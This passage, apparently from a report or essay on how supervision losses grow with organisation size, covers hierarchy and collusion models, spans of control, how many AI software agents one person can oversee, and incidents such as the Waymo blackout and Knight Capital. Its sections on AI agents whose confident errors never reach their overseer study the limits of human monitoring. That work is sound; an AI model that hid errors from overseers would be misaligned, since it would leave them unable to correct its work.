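Goubko and Mishin's model also lets a manager's effort affect everyone below. An organization's size is limited in the model if the cost of managing a unit rises more than in proportion to the unit's size; otherwise there may be no limit. Because managers' pay in the model just covers the cost of managing, pay roughly indicates which case applies. Goubko and Mishin cite estimates that the exponent relating pay to unit size is between 0.2 and 0.4, so the manager of a unit ten times as large earns about 1.6 to 2.5 times as much. A limit would require an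 exponent above 1. These estimates make unlimited growth look more likely, though Goubko and Mishin regard both cases as plausible and want better estimates. Pay may also be a poor measure of the losses a manager's mistakes cause.

Managers can withhold information as well as effort. *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale* (McAfee and McMillan, 1990) models a firm whose managers know more than its owner about what it can produce. A manager can profit from that knowledge, for example by claiming that a target is harder to reach than it is. The owner can recover some of that profit by paying less than the full value of additional output, but the firm then produces less efficiently. In the model, the inefficiency varies with the length of the hierarchy, and the cost of running the hierarchy limits the firm's size. Random checks on effort would not solve this problem, since a manager can work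 hard and still conceal what the firm could produce.

### Supervisors who take the worker's side

Calvo and Wellisz assume that supervisors report honestly. Jean Tirole dropped that assumption in 1986. In his model, as Mookherjee explains it, a worker knows whether a job is easy or hard and the owner doesn't. On an easy job, the worker could pretend it was hard, deliver only what a hard job would allow and put in less effort. To prevent this, the owner pays a bonus for the better result that an easy job makes possible.

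The owner can save some of that money by hiring a supervisor, who sometimes finds proof that a job was easy. With such proof, the owner can demand the better result without paying the bonus. But the worker can bribe the supervisor to hide the proof. If the bonus is 100, the worker comes out ahead with any bribe below 100, and a supervisor on a fixed salary loses nothing by accepting. Tirole assumes that the supervisor can hide proof but can't invent it.

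The owner can respond by rewarding the supervisor for handing over proof, and by reducing the worker's bonus so that the worker has less to protect. But the reward makes the supervisor's income depend on whether he happens to find proof, so a cautious supervisor will want extra pay for the risk, and a smaller bonus makes the worker try less hard. If the supervisor doesn't mind risk at all, the problem disappears, because the owner can in effect sell him the firm and let him keep whatever he saves. Even a very cautious supervisor can be worth hiring if his pay is low enough, since he will gladly provide proof that a job was hard, which also helps the worker.

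Tirole's model shows that collusion is costly, but its firm has only three people, so it doesn't show that collusion gets worse with size. Datta gives an example in which it does. The owner judges supervisors by auditing the workers in their divisions, and catches collusion when audit reports at neighbouring levels contradict each other. The firm can grow only by adding levels, and contradictions become less likely as levels are added. Collusion therefore gets harder to catch, which limits the firm's size.

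Collusion doesn't limit the growth of Tsumagari's firm, because the firm adds new supervisors alongside the old ones. Their areas overlap, so the owner can always compare neighbouring supervisors' reports. Kofman and Lawarrée (1993) added a similar check to Tirole's model, in which outside auditors review the reports of internal auditors who may be colluding with the workers. The effect of size therefore depends partly on who checks whom. A firm that adds levels without adding independent sources of information gives its supervisors more room to collude.

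### When everyone wants the same thing

A firm could solve every problem of honesty and effort and still have trouble fitting its work together. The simplest way to see coordination loss grow is to count the possible connections between people. Each of *n* people can talk to *n* − 1 others, and each conversation involves two people, so the number of pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2.

Ten people make 45 pairs, and 100 people make 4,950. If every pair needed ten minutes a week to agree on what they were doing, each person would spend an hour and a half a week on it in a group of ten, and sixteen and a half hours in a group of 100. In a group of 241, coordination would take up each person's entire 40-hour week.

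Firms with 241 employees do exist, because most pairs of employees have little to discuss. Organisations also divide work into units so that most coordination happens within them. If 100 people work in ten teams of ten and only the team leaders talk across teams, each team has 45 pairs, and so does the group of leaders. That makes 495 pairs instead of 4,950. An ordinary team member is back to an hour and a half a week, and a leader spends three hours.

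Dividing people into teams, and their leaders into groups, keeps the coordination burden roughly proportional to the size of the firm. If 1,000 people work in teams of ten, and the leaders at each level also form groups of ten, 4,995 pairs have to coordinate instead of 499,500. That is about five pairs per person, the same as in a firm of 100 organized this way. The number of pairs grows with the square of the workforce only if everyone has to coordinate with everyone else.

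But the division also makes some messages pass through more people. Suppose a worker needs something from a worker in a distant part of the 1,000-person firm. Her request goes in turn to her team leader, a more senior leader, another senior leader, the other team's leader and the other worker. If 90% of the content survives each of those five steps, 59% arrives. The firm spends less time on coordination but accepts more distortion. This trade-off is worthwhile when teams can do most of their work on their own, but not when their tasks depend heavily on one another.

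Specialisation makes that dependence more likely. *Effort Complementarity and Firm Size* (2013) summarises an argument by the economists Becker and Murphy that a larger firm can let people specialise more narrowly, but must then spend more on combining their work. Goubko and Mishin model an extreme version, in which output depends on whichever worker produces least. A kitchen faces a similar problem when a table can't eat until every dish is ready. If each dish has a 99% chance of being ready on time, an order of ten dishes has about a 90% chance of going out on time. A banquet of 100 dishes has only a 37% chance, even though every cook is as reliable as before. Keeping finished dishes warm or letting tables start separately would help.

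Delay grows much more slowly than the workforce. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* models a hierarchy that tries to keep both its wage bill and the cost of slow decisions low. Both costs arise even when staff are diligent and honest. With a span of ten, decisions pass through three steps in a firm of 1,000 workers and six in a firm of a million. If each step takes a day, the larger firm waits three days longer, which may matter a great deal in a newsroom but little in road-building.

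### What researchers have measured

Models can show how a loss might grow, but not whether it does in real organisations. The management scholar William Ouchi looked for control loss in 215 departments, using 2,363 questionnaires. He distinguished behaviour control, which is watching how people work, from output control, which is measuring what they produce. He compared levels of the hierarchy to see whether a form of control used at one level reappeared at the next.

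Output control passed down through three levels with relatively little loss, but behaviour control showed almost no consistency between levels. Ouchi attributed this to behaviour control's dependence on local conditions, which may lead one manager to supervise methods closely while the manager above does not. A lack of consistency therefore isn't necessarily a failure. For example, a head chef may have good reason to watch a new cook's knife work even though the restaurant's owner only looks at the takings.

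Ouchi also found support, in data from 78 department-store companies, for the idea that large organisations turn to output measures because of their size. This makes sense if sales figures are easier to pass up a hierarchy than impressions of how someone works. But relying on figures limits what people at the top can know, since a bad method can produce good figures, as in Passi and Singh's fruit-fly case. Ouchi's finding therefore gives some reason to think that control by results can extend across a large organisation, but not that it will catch everything a closer supervisor would.

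The largest of these studies to examine the effect on business performance is *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* (Canbäck, 2004), which covers 784 American manufacturers with annual sales above $500 million. Canbäck took four disadvantages of size from Williamson's later work and found a measurable stand-in for each. He then used structural equation modelling, which estimates many relationships at once, to estimate how each related to growth between 1993 and 1998 and to profitability. He measured profitability as the return on shareholders' money minus its cost.

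The table shows standardised effects. The −0.61, for example, means that a firm one standard deviation higher on insular management grew 0.61 standard deviations more slowly, with the other factors in the model held constant. An asterisk marks an estimate that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Disadvantage of size | Stand-in | Growth | Profitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alienated employees | Labour cost per employee | −0.14 | −0.09 |
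| Insular management | Age of company and tenure of leaders | −0.61* | −0.46 |
| Weak incentives | Research spending as a share of sales | −0.06 | −0.37* |
| Distorted communication | Number of levels | +0.09 | −0.16 |

Only two of the eight estimates pass the test, though Canbäck drew his conclusions from a larger set of analyses. He concluded that these disadvantages increase with firm size, and that alienation, insularity and weak incentives hurt performance. His result for distorted communication, the loss closest to Williamson's original model, was inconclusive (p = 21.2%). He also found that economies of scale had an effect of +0.48 on profitability and that firms with separate divisions tended to do better, which fits the case for dividing up work. In his account, the advantages and disadvantages of size roughly cancel out, so large firms don't perform obviously worse than small ones.

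The stand-in measures are a serious weakness. An old company may grow slowly because its market is old, and research spending is a very indirect measure of incentives. Canbäck had labour cost figures for only 146 of the firms and the number of levels for 386. The study also compares firms at one time rather than following them as they grow. It is decent evidence that something about large, established firms holds back their growth, but weak evidence about what that is. It found no clear effect from extra levels, which is mild evidence against the idea that distortion at each level seriously harms large firms, though firms may add levels only where they can manage the distortion.

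### When losses grow

Distortion grows with size when a message passes through more people or systems and each changes it a little. An accounts office that goes from 1,000 to 10,000 invoices may not have this problem. If the clerk gives her instructions directly to the software that handles every invoice, they are passed on only once at either volume. The problem would appear if one software agent passed her instructions to a second, which passed them to a third, and nobody compared the final result with what she asked for.

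Losses from low effort or differing aims can stay a constant share of the work as an organisation grows, if checks are unpredictable, checkers are honest and their number keeps up with the work. That share grows when a fixed group of people has to oversee more and more work. Collusion is more likely to grow when all the evidence about a supervisor comes through her own hierarchy. Managers' private knowledge can also cost the owner more as levels of management are added, even if everyone works hard.

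Coordination loss grows faster than the organisation when every part depends on every other, and roughly in proportion to its size when people can divide the work into largely separate units. Invoices are usually easy to divide, since a mistake on one seldom affects another. A large computer program is harder to divide, because a change in one part can break another that nobody thought to check.

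## How much can one supervisor cover?

Management writers spent decades looking for the right span of control, or number of subordinates per supervisor. Graicunas argued for four and Urwick for six. But when Joan Woodward studied British industrial firms, she found that first-line supervisors in mass production averaged 50 subordinates and that some had 90 (Meier and Bohte, *Span of Control and Public Organizations*, 2003).

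Asking what takes up a supervisor's time is more useful than counting the supervisor's relationships. Graicunas, a consultant writing in 1933, counted a manager's relationships with each subordinate and with every pair and larger group of them. By his count, four subordinates make 44 relationships and eight make more than a thousand, according to Leth's *How many direct reports is too many?* (2026). But a foreman whose 50 workers run similar machines can ignore almost all of these relationships.

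### Management by exception

*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) describes a model in which managers spend their time on problems that workers can't solve. Workers learn to solve the easiest or most common problems, because they will use that knowledge often, and pass the rest to someone who has learnt to solve harder ones. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his job this way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

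The span follows from how often workers need help and how long helping takes. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, set out a simple version:

1. Each worker meets one problem per unit of time, say a day.
2. Workers solve a fraction *z* of their problems and pass on the remaining 1 − *z*.
3. Each problem passed on takes the manager a fraction *h* of her day, whether or not she can solve it.
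4. With *n* workers, she spends *h* × *n* × (1 − *z*) of her day helping. Her day is full when this equals 1, so

span = 1 ÷ [*h*(1 − *z*)].

Suppose each request takes a fifth of the manager's day (*h* = 0.2). If workers solve 75% of their problems, she can cover 20 workers, who bring her five problems a day. If they solve 95%, she can cover 100 and still gets five problems a day.

The arrangement raises output because one manager's knowledge helps many workers. If twenty workers each get one problem a day and can solve 75% of them, they solve 15 a day on their own. With a manager who can solve 98% of all problems, they solve 19.6. She adds 4.6 solved problems a day, whereas she could solve at most one as a worker.

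Garicano's model is the best formal argument that human oversight can keep pace with automation, because it lets a firm grow without adding managers as long as the share of problems that workers pass on falls fast enough. Williamson assumed how quickly control weakens as a span widens, and Calvo and Wellisz's firm needed more supervisors whenever it hired more workers. In Garicano's model, small improvements also matter more as workers get better. Raising *z*, the share of problems workers solve themselves, from 75% to 76% adds less than one worker to a manager's span, but raising it from 98% to 99% doubles the span from 250 to 500.

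However, the formula leaves the manager no spare time. If 100 workers each have a 5% chance of needing help on a given day, more than five will need it on about 38% of days. Some will then have to wait, or the firm will have to give her a smaller team than the formula allows.

Firms can widen a span by raising *z* or lowering *h*. A searchable manual raises *z*, because workers find more answers themselves. A chat program lowers *h*, because asking takes less time, but it also gives workers less reason to learn the answers. If *h* falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and *z* falls from 75% to 50%, the manager still covers 20 people but handles ten problems a day instead of five. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) credits Bloom and co-authors with the insight that a change in communication costs can move problem-solving up or down a hierarchy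 and so alter its spans. New technology can therefore change who makes decisions even when the organisation chart stays the same.

### When the workers are software

Ide and Talamàs add AI to this model. Every AI agent solves the same fraction of problems, passes on the rest, and is a perfect substitute for a person with the same knowledge. Computing power is plentiful, so human time limits how many AI agents people can help.

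AI's effect on managers' spans depends on how capable it is. If its knowledge only matches that of someone who was a worker before AI arrived, the most knowledgeable managers end up with smaller teams, because they switch from helping the best human workers to helping AI agents, which need help more often. Less knowledgeable managers get larger teams, because the workers they now help know more than their previous ones. If the AI's knowledge matches that of someone who was already a manager, spans widen for everyone who remains a manager.

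Ide and Talamàs illustrate their results with *h* = 0.5 and human knowledge spread evenly from 0 to 1. Under the formula, the most knowledgeable manager then oversees about 8.5 workers before AI. Her span falls to about 3.5 if AI solves 42.5% of problems and rises to about 13 if AI solves 85%. She earns more even with the smaller team, because her workers cost less. A firm could therefore make good use of AI while its most knowledgeable managers oversee fewer workers.

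These results come from a model and depend on software passing on problems it can't solve as reliably as people do. Ide and Talamàs assume that everyone's knowledge is perfectly observable. A real firm would have to find out which problems its software can solve, and that might take a lot of checking.

### Errors that nobody passes up

In Garicano's model, workers know which problems they can't solve, but a software agent can make a confident error that never reaches its overseer. Because she spends no time on these errors, she seems able to supervise more agents than she can.

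A small change to the formula shows how misleading this can be. Suppose workers notice only a fraction *d* of the problems they can't solve. Then

span = 1 ÷ [*h* × *d* × (1 − *z*)]

and, for each worker,

unnoticed errors = (1 − *d*)(1 − *z*).

With *h* = 0.2 and *z* = 75%, a manager can cover 20 workers who notice every problem they can't solve. If they notice only half, she appears able to cover 40. She still gets five requests a day, but the workers also send out five wrong answers a day without asking her. Workers who never notice their mistakes would never ask for help, so one manager could seemingly oversee any number of them. A wide span and a manageable workload are evidence of good oversight only if someone also measures the errors workers don't report.

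The obvious remedy is for the manager to check finished work as well. Let *z* now be the share of problems that workers finish themselves, rightly or wrongly, and suppose that checking one takes a fraction *c* of her day. If she checks all of them,

span = 1 ÷ [*h*(1 − *z*) + *cz*].

The table uses *h* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.05, so a check takes a quarter as long as a request for help.

| Share workers finish themselves | Span with no checks | Span if she checks one in ten | Span if she checks everything |
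|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| 95% | 100 | 68 | 17 |
| 99% | 500 | 144 | 19 |

In this example, a manager who checks everything can cover at most 20 workers, even if they never ask for help. Checking one item in ten keeps much of the gain from better workers but misses most of the errors they don't notice themselves. The case for giving one manager far more workers therefore depends on finding errors without a person checking every item.

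Xu and colleagues extend Garicano's model to include generative AI that can be confidently wrong. They assume that its error rate doesn't necessarily fall as it becomes able to do more, that people spend time checking and correcting its work, and that they can check answers only within their own expertise. In their model, a firm that automates workers' tasks therefore does best to hire fewer but more knowledgeable workers, who check the AI's output and refer less of it to experts.

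In the model, the number of workers per expert first falls and then rises as AI improves. This happens whether firms use AI to replace or assist workers or experts. When AI replaces workers' tasks, the firm soon needs fewer workers but about as many experts. Later, the remaining workers know enough to ask for less help, so the firm needs fewer experts too.

Span is the number of human workers per expert. If a firm with 100 workers and five experts cuts its workforce to 60 while software makes up the lost output, the span falls from 20 to 12, but each expert is responsible for as much output as before. Xu and colleagues conclude that firms shouldn't remove experts too early, because demand for them may hold steady or rise for a while. Their model gives a reason to expect this but doesn't show when demand would start to fall.

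### Spans in real organisations

Managers are supervising more people on average. According to Gallup, an average of 12.1 people reported to each American manager in 2025, up from 10.9 in 2024 and nearly 50% more than in 2013. Leth describes research by Neilson and Wulf which found that the number of people reporting to chief executives roughly doubled between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s, from about five to nearly ten. He attributes the change to budgets and the removal of management layers rather than to any discovery about how much people can attend to.

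Very large teams account for the latest rise in average team size, and the median is only five or six, according to Allwork.Space's *Managers are being stretched thin as average team size jumps to 12* (2026). HR Brew's *Middle managers are feeling the pressure of flattened corporate structures* (2026) reports Gallup's finding that 66% of managers oversee fewer than ten people, while 13% oversee 25 or more. If nine managers have five people each and one has 75, for example, the average is 12, though no team is close to that size.

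Some firms are going much further. *The megamanager era* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Meta's applied AI engineering division has 50 employees per manager, and warns that coaching is among the first things to suffer as spans widen. But the number of people who report to a manager doesn't show how well she oversees them. Researchers have to compare spans with results to learn that.

*Supervisory Span, Relational Coordination and Flight Departure Performance* (Gittell, 2001) found that airline supervisors with fewer people got them to coordinate better, which improved departure performance. The study combined surveys and company records from several sites with interviews and other qualitative evidence. The qualitative evidence suggested that these supervisors worked alongside their staff and gave them a lot of coaching and feedback.

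Meier and Bohte, by contrast, found higher test scores in Texas school districts with more teachers per school administrator. They studied 678 districts from 1994 to 1997, with about 2,700 yearly observations, and allowed for differences in class size, teachers' pay and experience, spending, and students' poverty and ethnicity. Districts averaged 13.8 teachers per administrator, with a range of 3 to 30.5.

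The difference was small. Having ten more teachers per administrator was associated with an increase of about 1.1 points in average scores, roughly as much as having one fewer student per class. The wider span may not have caused the increase, since a district with fewer discipline problems, for instance, might need fewer administrators and also get better results. The study is better evidence that wide spans can coexist with good results than that they cause them.

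Meier and Bohte also found that administrators had fewer teachers each in districts where staff did more varied jobs, teachers left more often or the student body was more ethnically mixed. They had more in larger districts, where teachers were more experienced and, surprisingly, where teachers were spread across more kinds of programme, such as special and vocational education. Meier and Bohte suggest that specialist teachers handled much of this variety themselves. That would fit Garicano's model, in which knowledgeable workers need less of a manager's time.

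Production can suffer when a firm widens spans before workers are ready. El-Khalil's *Effectiveness of increasing span of control on operational performance variables* compared 67 North American General Motors, Ford and Chrysler plants before and after 2009. The average span rose by 139%, and production lost through operators' mistakes, such as missing or wrongly fitted parts, rose by 90%. The measure of vehicles or parts made right the first time worsened by 2%, while absenteeism fell by 4%. The plants that increased their spans least mostly improved on all three measures.

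The wider spans probably explain only part of this. Over the same period the companies cut plant workforces by about a quarter to a third and gave workers more responsibilities with little training. They also created team leaders to relieve the supervisors, but union rules stopped the leaders from giving binding orders, and many lacked the technical skills. Still, 98% of the managers El-Khalil asked named supervisors' larger teams as the main problem, because supervisors were managing by exception and had too little time to respond to everything that went wrong during a shift.

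These results needn't conflict, because the supervisors were doing different jobs. Coaching takes time for each person even when nothing has gone wrong, so it is hard for one supervisor to coach a large team. Answering occasional questions from experienced staff takes much less time. But coaching can also raise the share of problems that people later solve on their own, so a firm that cuts it to give each manager more staff may spend less on managers now and face more requests for help later.

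How many people one supervisor can cover also depends on the work. A wide span is easier when people can work independently, as teachers usually can, than when they have to wait for each other, as the groups preparing a flight do. It is also easier when tasks are similar, because the supervisor can reuse one answer many times. And if results are easy to measure, as with standardised tests, the supervisor can spend less time watching how people work, though she may miss whatever the test leaves out.

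Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg conclude in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* that early empirical research has confirmed many of the main implications of this type of theory, though they both helped develop the theory and describe the research as still young. Evidence that people refer hard problems upwards doesn't show that software agents will refer the right ones.

### How many software agents can one person oversee?

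Software agents don't need some of the attention that people do. In a late-2025 Gartner survey of 2,947 employees and managers, managers spent an average of nine hours a week on employees' personal and emotional concerns, according to IT-Online's *Workload piles up for HR managers* (2026). Freeing those nine hours in a 40-hour week would let a manager do 29% more of her other work. If that work grows in proportion to her team, she could go from supervising 12 people to about 15. She could oversee hundreds of software agents only if each one also took far less of her time in other ways.

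Brian Elliott's limit of two or three software agents is an anecdote, and he attributes it to the mental load of following several at once, not to any measurement of missed errors. The Irish Times columnist points out that agents also often go wrong without crashing or showing an error message. Someone who is running ten agents and gets no alerts from nine of them can't tell from that whether the nine are working properly.

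A simple calculation shows why limits could differ so much between users. Suppose each software agent works alone for a certain time and then needs the person's attention before it can continue. Then

largest number she can keep busy = (time working alone + attention needed) ÷ attention needed.

If software agents each run for 20 minutes and then need five minutes of attention, one supervisor can keep five of them busy. If she also needs five minutes to remember what each one was doing, the number falls to three. Three is close to Elliott's limit, though he gave no such timings. People who operate several robots or vehicles at once face the same trade-off.

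Longer runs raise the limit only if the attention needed at the end grows more slowly than the runs do. If a software agent works for four hours and then needs ten minutes of attention, one person can keep 25 agents busy. If she needs an hour to understand the work, she can keep only five busy. In both cases she has no time for anything else, and the calculation doesn't show how many mistakes she would catch.

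The number of software agents a company runs doesn't measure the span either. Suppose a firm with 1,000 engineers runs 10,000 agents at once. That is ten per engineer, but an agent that runs unwatched for a minute counts the same as one that an engineer follows all afternoon. The ratio also doesn't show how much of the work anyone checked.

A controlled trial could measure more directly how many agents one person can supervise. Researchers could randomly assign experienced programmers to oversee one, three or ten software agents on similar tasks, with the same number of planted errors per task, and record how many errors each programmer caught and how long the work took. If programmers with ten agents caught as large a share of the errors as those with one, they could supervise ten equally well on that kind of work. If they finished more tasks but caught a smaller share, some of their speed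 would have come from weaker oversight. The trial would also have to last long enough for the programmers to get tired and come to trust the software.

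## Does capital intensity make control easier or harder?

A supervisor who takes on more machines or software agents also takes charge of more capital. This may make control easier, because machines do some of the supervising. A conveyor belt sets the pace of work, so a foreman doesn't have to tell people to keep up, and an electronic till records every sale. But more capital may also make control harder, because each lapse does more damage. Someone who looks away from the controls of a food factory may ruin thousands of meals, while a cook who looks away from a pan may burn only one. If the factory's ovens feed straight into a packing line, the packers have to stop too.

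Both arguments can be right, because one is about how much supervision a given amount of output requires and the other is about how much damage a failure does.

### When machines do the supervising

*Technology* (Dawson, 1992), a chapter of a textbook on organisations, contrasts an assembly-line worker with a laboratory technician. The worker repeats a few small tasks in a carefully controlled and monitored setting, while the technician decides how to do her work and is only loosely supervised. Machines can also provide information about work. In an oil refinery or a nuclear power plant, one screen can show everything relevant about how the plant is running, so a manager doesn't have to piece it together from several people's reports.

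But new machinery can create a need for supervision. Dawson describes a Tavistock Institute of Human Relations study of coal mines in Durham, England. The miners originally worked in groups of six that largely chose their own members and shared a bonus. Their supervisor, the deputy, mostly provided services to them. After the mines brought in a conveyor belt and divided the tasks among separate workers, the deputy had to exert much more control, the miners resisted, and productivity fell.

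The mines later reorganised the work but kept the belt. A team of forty miners shared their pay, and those who finished one stage went on to the next. The team largely ran itself, and output, costs and absenteeism all improved. The belt was the same in both arrangements, so the extra supervision came from how managers had divided the work. The Tavistock researchers weren't neutral observers, since they advised on the reorganisation and championed such teams.

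### Woodward's firms in South Essex

Joan Woodward made the best-known comparison of supervision under different technologies. The *Introduction* (2010) to a volume of essays in her honour recounts that she did the research at a technical college in South East Essex and first reported it in a 1958 pamphlet, *Management and Technology*. She surveyed 100 firms and sorted them by how they produced things. Unit production means making single items or small batches, often to order. Mass production means making large numbers of the same thing. Process production means running a continuous flow, as a chemical works does. Textbooks usually give her results as follows:

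| | Unit | Mass | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of management | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Workers per first-line supervisor | 23 | 48 | 15 |
| Staff per manager | 23 | 16 | 8 |

In these figures, the first-line span of control doubles in mass production and then falls to its lowest value in process production. Some summaries of her work instead describe it as falling steadily as technology advances. The number of staff per manager does fall steadily.

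According to Dawson, Woodward argued that technical control systems had removed the need for close supervision in the process firms and so improved relations between managers and workers. The small span in these firms can make them seem to need the most supervision, but it is consistent with her view if a plant needs few workers. Fifteen people may report to one supervisor because only fifteen people run that part of the plant.

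The number of supervisors per worker also differs from the number per unit of output:

supervisors per unit of output = 1 ÷ (span × output per worker).

Suppose a mass-production firm has 480 workers and a process firm makes goods of the same value with 48. At Woodward's spans of 48 workers per first-line supervisor in mass production and 15 in process production, the first firm needs ten supervisors and the second needs three or four. A process firm needs fewer supervisors for the same output whenever its workers each produce more than 3.2 times as much as mass-production workers (48 ÷ 15). It needs fewer managers overall when its workers each produce more than about twice as much (16 ÷ 8). Continuous plants often exceed both thresholds, but Woodward's table doesn't include output per worker, so it can't confirm that the firms she studied did.

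Woodward's categories are only a rough guide to capital intensity, since a unit producer may own very expensive machines. David Hickson, Derek Pugh and Diana Pheysey studied organisations in the English Midlands in the 1960s and found that size explained more about an organisation's structure than technology did, except close to the production work itself. First-line spans are close to that work, so their finding applies more to Woodward's results on levels of management than to her results on spans.

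For *The Influence of Social Structure, Technology, and Background Factors on Supervisory Style*, Chen (1974) interviewed 114 first-line supervisors in seven industries. Chen considered Woodward's categories too coarse for comparing work groups, but found that technology affected how supervisors spent their time, partly because technical advances brought more planning and paperwork. So supervisors who no longer have to watch people closely may not gain much free time.

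Duncan Gallie's study of four BP oil refineries tested Woodward's claim about better relations. He compared a more advanced and a less advanced refinery in France with a similar pair in England. According to Dawson, he found that advanced automation was compatible with very different relations between workers and managers, and that national culture and institutions mattered much more. The study didn't test Woodward's figures on spans of control, but it suggests that buying the same equipment won't give two firms the same kind of control.

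### One operator and many robots

The earlier calculation of how many software agents one person can keep busy also works for robots. Researchers who study people operating several robots call the result the fan-out and write it as

fan-out = (time a robot can be left alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1.

If each robot can run alone for 20 minutes and then needs two minutes of help, one operator can handle 11 robots. If better robots can run alone for 200 minutes, she can handle 101.

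The formula assumes that robots need help at different times. Suppose instead that a shared fault stops all 101 at once. The operator has to help 100 robots before she gets to the last one, which therefore waits 200 minutes, or three hours and twenty minutes. With 11 robots, the longest wait would have been 20 minutes. This is no coincidence, because

longest wait = (fan-out − 1) × time each intervention takes = time a robot can be left alone.

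If a company uses every gain in reliability to give each operator more robots, the longest wait after a shared fault grows in proportion to reliability. The company would not notice this on an ordinary day, because the operator is fully occupied with either 11 robots or 101 and handles the same number of requests per hour. Reducing the longest wait for 101 robots to 20 minutes would take ten operators, the same number needed for 101 of the less reliable robots, so the company would save nothing on operators. All this assumes that the operator stays alert and that one robot's trouble doesn't make another's worse.

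### When the traffic lights went out

Waymo, the leading American driverless taxi service, had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per assistant, though some of the cars will have been parked. The fleet provided more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 per on-duty assistant per hour.

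When a car's software can't determine what to do, it sends a question to an assistant, who replies with advice that the software can reject. The assistants don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. This arrangement, called management by exception, works only if the software detects when it needs help.

Outsiders can't calculate how close the assistants are to their limit. If all 3,000 cars were on the road and each request took one minute, 70 assistants could keep up only if each car ran for at least 42 minutes between requests. But *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on letters to seven companies, found that all seven refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars.

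On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog.

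Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble with the lights for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests rose well above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. It counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96% of them the car then drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

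A blackout like this makes many cars ask for help at once. It also makes each car ask more often, which lowers the fan-out. Suppose 20 assistants cover 800 cars, or 40 each, and each answer takes a minute. If a car normally drives for an hour between questions, one assistant could cover 61 cars, so she can easily handle 40. If the blackout cuts that hour to five minutes, she can cover only six. With 40 cars, each one then gets an answer about every 40 minutes, and spends five of those minutes driving, one getting help and 34 waiting.

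In this example, bringing in 50 more assistants from quieter cities would cut the wait to about five minutes. Sharing assistants between cities therefore works well against local trouble, but it would help little with a fault that affects the whole fleet, because no city would have assistants to spare.

The people who could have dealt with stranded cars were also busy. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's emergency services, describes a day on which emergency calls were about 40% above average. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The blackout had also hit Waymo's facilities, so at about 3 p.m. the company began recalling some cars to its depot.

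The city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, so stopping new rides evidently didn't clear the streets straight away. SFMTA warns that its staff probably missed many incidents because they had more urgent work, and that it is hard to separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut.

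Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The cars stopped and requested human confirmation, as their designers intended. Waymo says it wrote the confirmation rules out of caution in its early days and needed to adapt them to its present scale. Requiring a human check for each car can work well with a small fleet but block the streets when the fleet is large.

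Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden rises in these requests and a way to notify cars that an area has lost power, so that they send fewer of them. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks, so more depends on the cars' software at dark junctions. How much this reduces safety is unclear, since human advice can also be wrong. The Markey report describes a federal investigation that found a Waymo had passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

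A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some stationary robotaxis were also blocking others, so someone might have to move particular cars first. Assistants who answer each car separately may clear a jam slowly even when they answer quickly. In the formula, each intervention takes longer when the machines are close together.

A failure in Wuhan was closer to the shared fault in the robot example. Gioino (2026) reported that more than a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu froze at the same time on 31 March 2026, trapping some passengers for up to two hours. Local police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026), which is too vague to show whether more remote staff would have helped. If the failure also cut the cars off from remote staff, adding more would have made no difference.

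When vehicles share software, a fault can affect all of them, but the company can also correct them all with one update. In May 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, and it issued a software update to fix them, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Retraining 4,000 human drivers would be much harder. But another Waymo later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, and in November flooding stopped several Waymo cars in San Francisco.

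*Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a report that Waymo wants to expand its fleet from roughly 4,000 cars to 20,000. At February's ratio of assistants to cars, the larger fleet would need about 470 assistants on duty. If the cars improve and Waymo employs far fewer than that, passengers may not notice until the next blackout. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and to require tests of whether those plans work.

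### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A stationary taxi delays people, but a malfunctioning trading system can keep losing money until someone stops it. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American firm that executed share orders for other brokers, lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of faulty trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission published its findings in 2013.

A technician had copied new software to seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market, and nobody checked the installation. The eighth server still held old code, and the new kind of order activated it. That code kept sending orders after the market had filled the customer's order. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than four million trades.

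Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but staff didn't usually read such messages as they arrived. Once trading went wrong, they tried to fix it by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This quick intervention spread the fault to those servers and made the loss worse, because staff didn't yet understand the problem.

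For failures of this kind, a rough formula is

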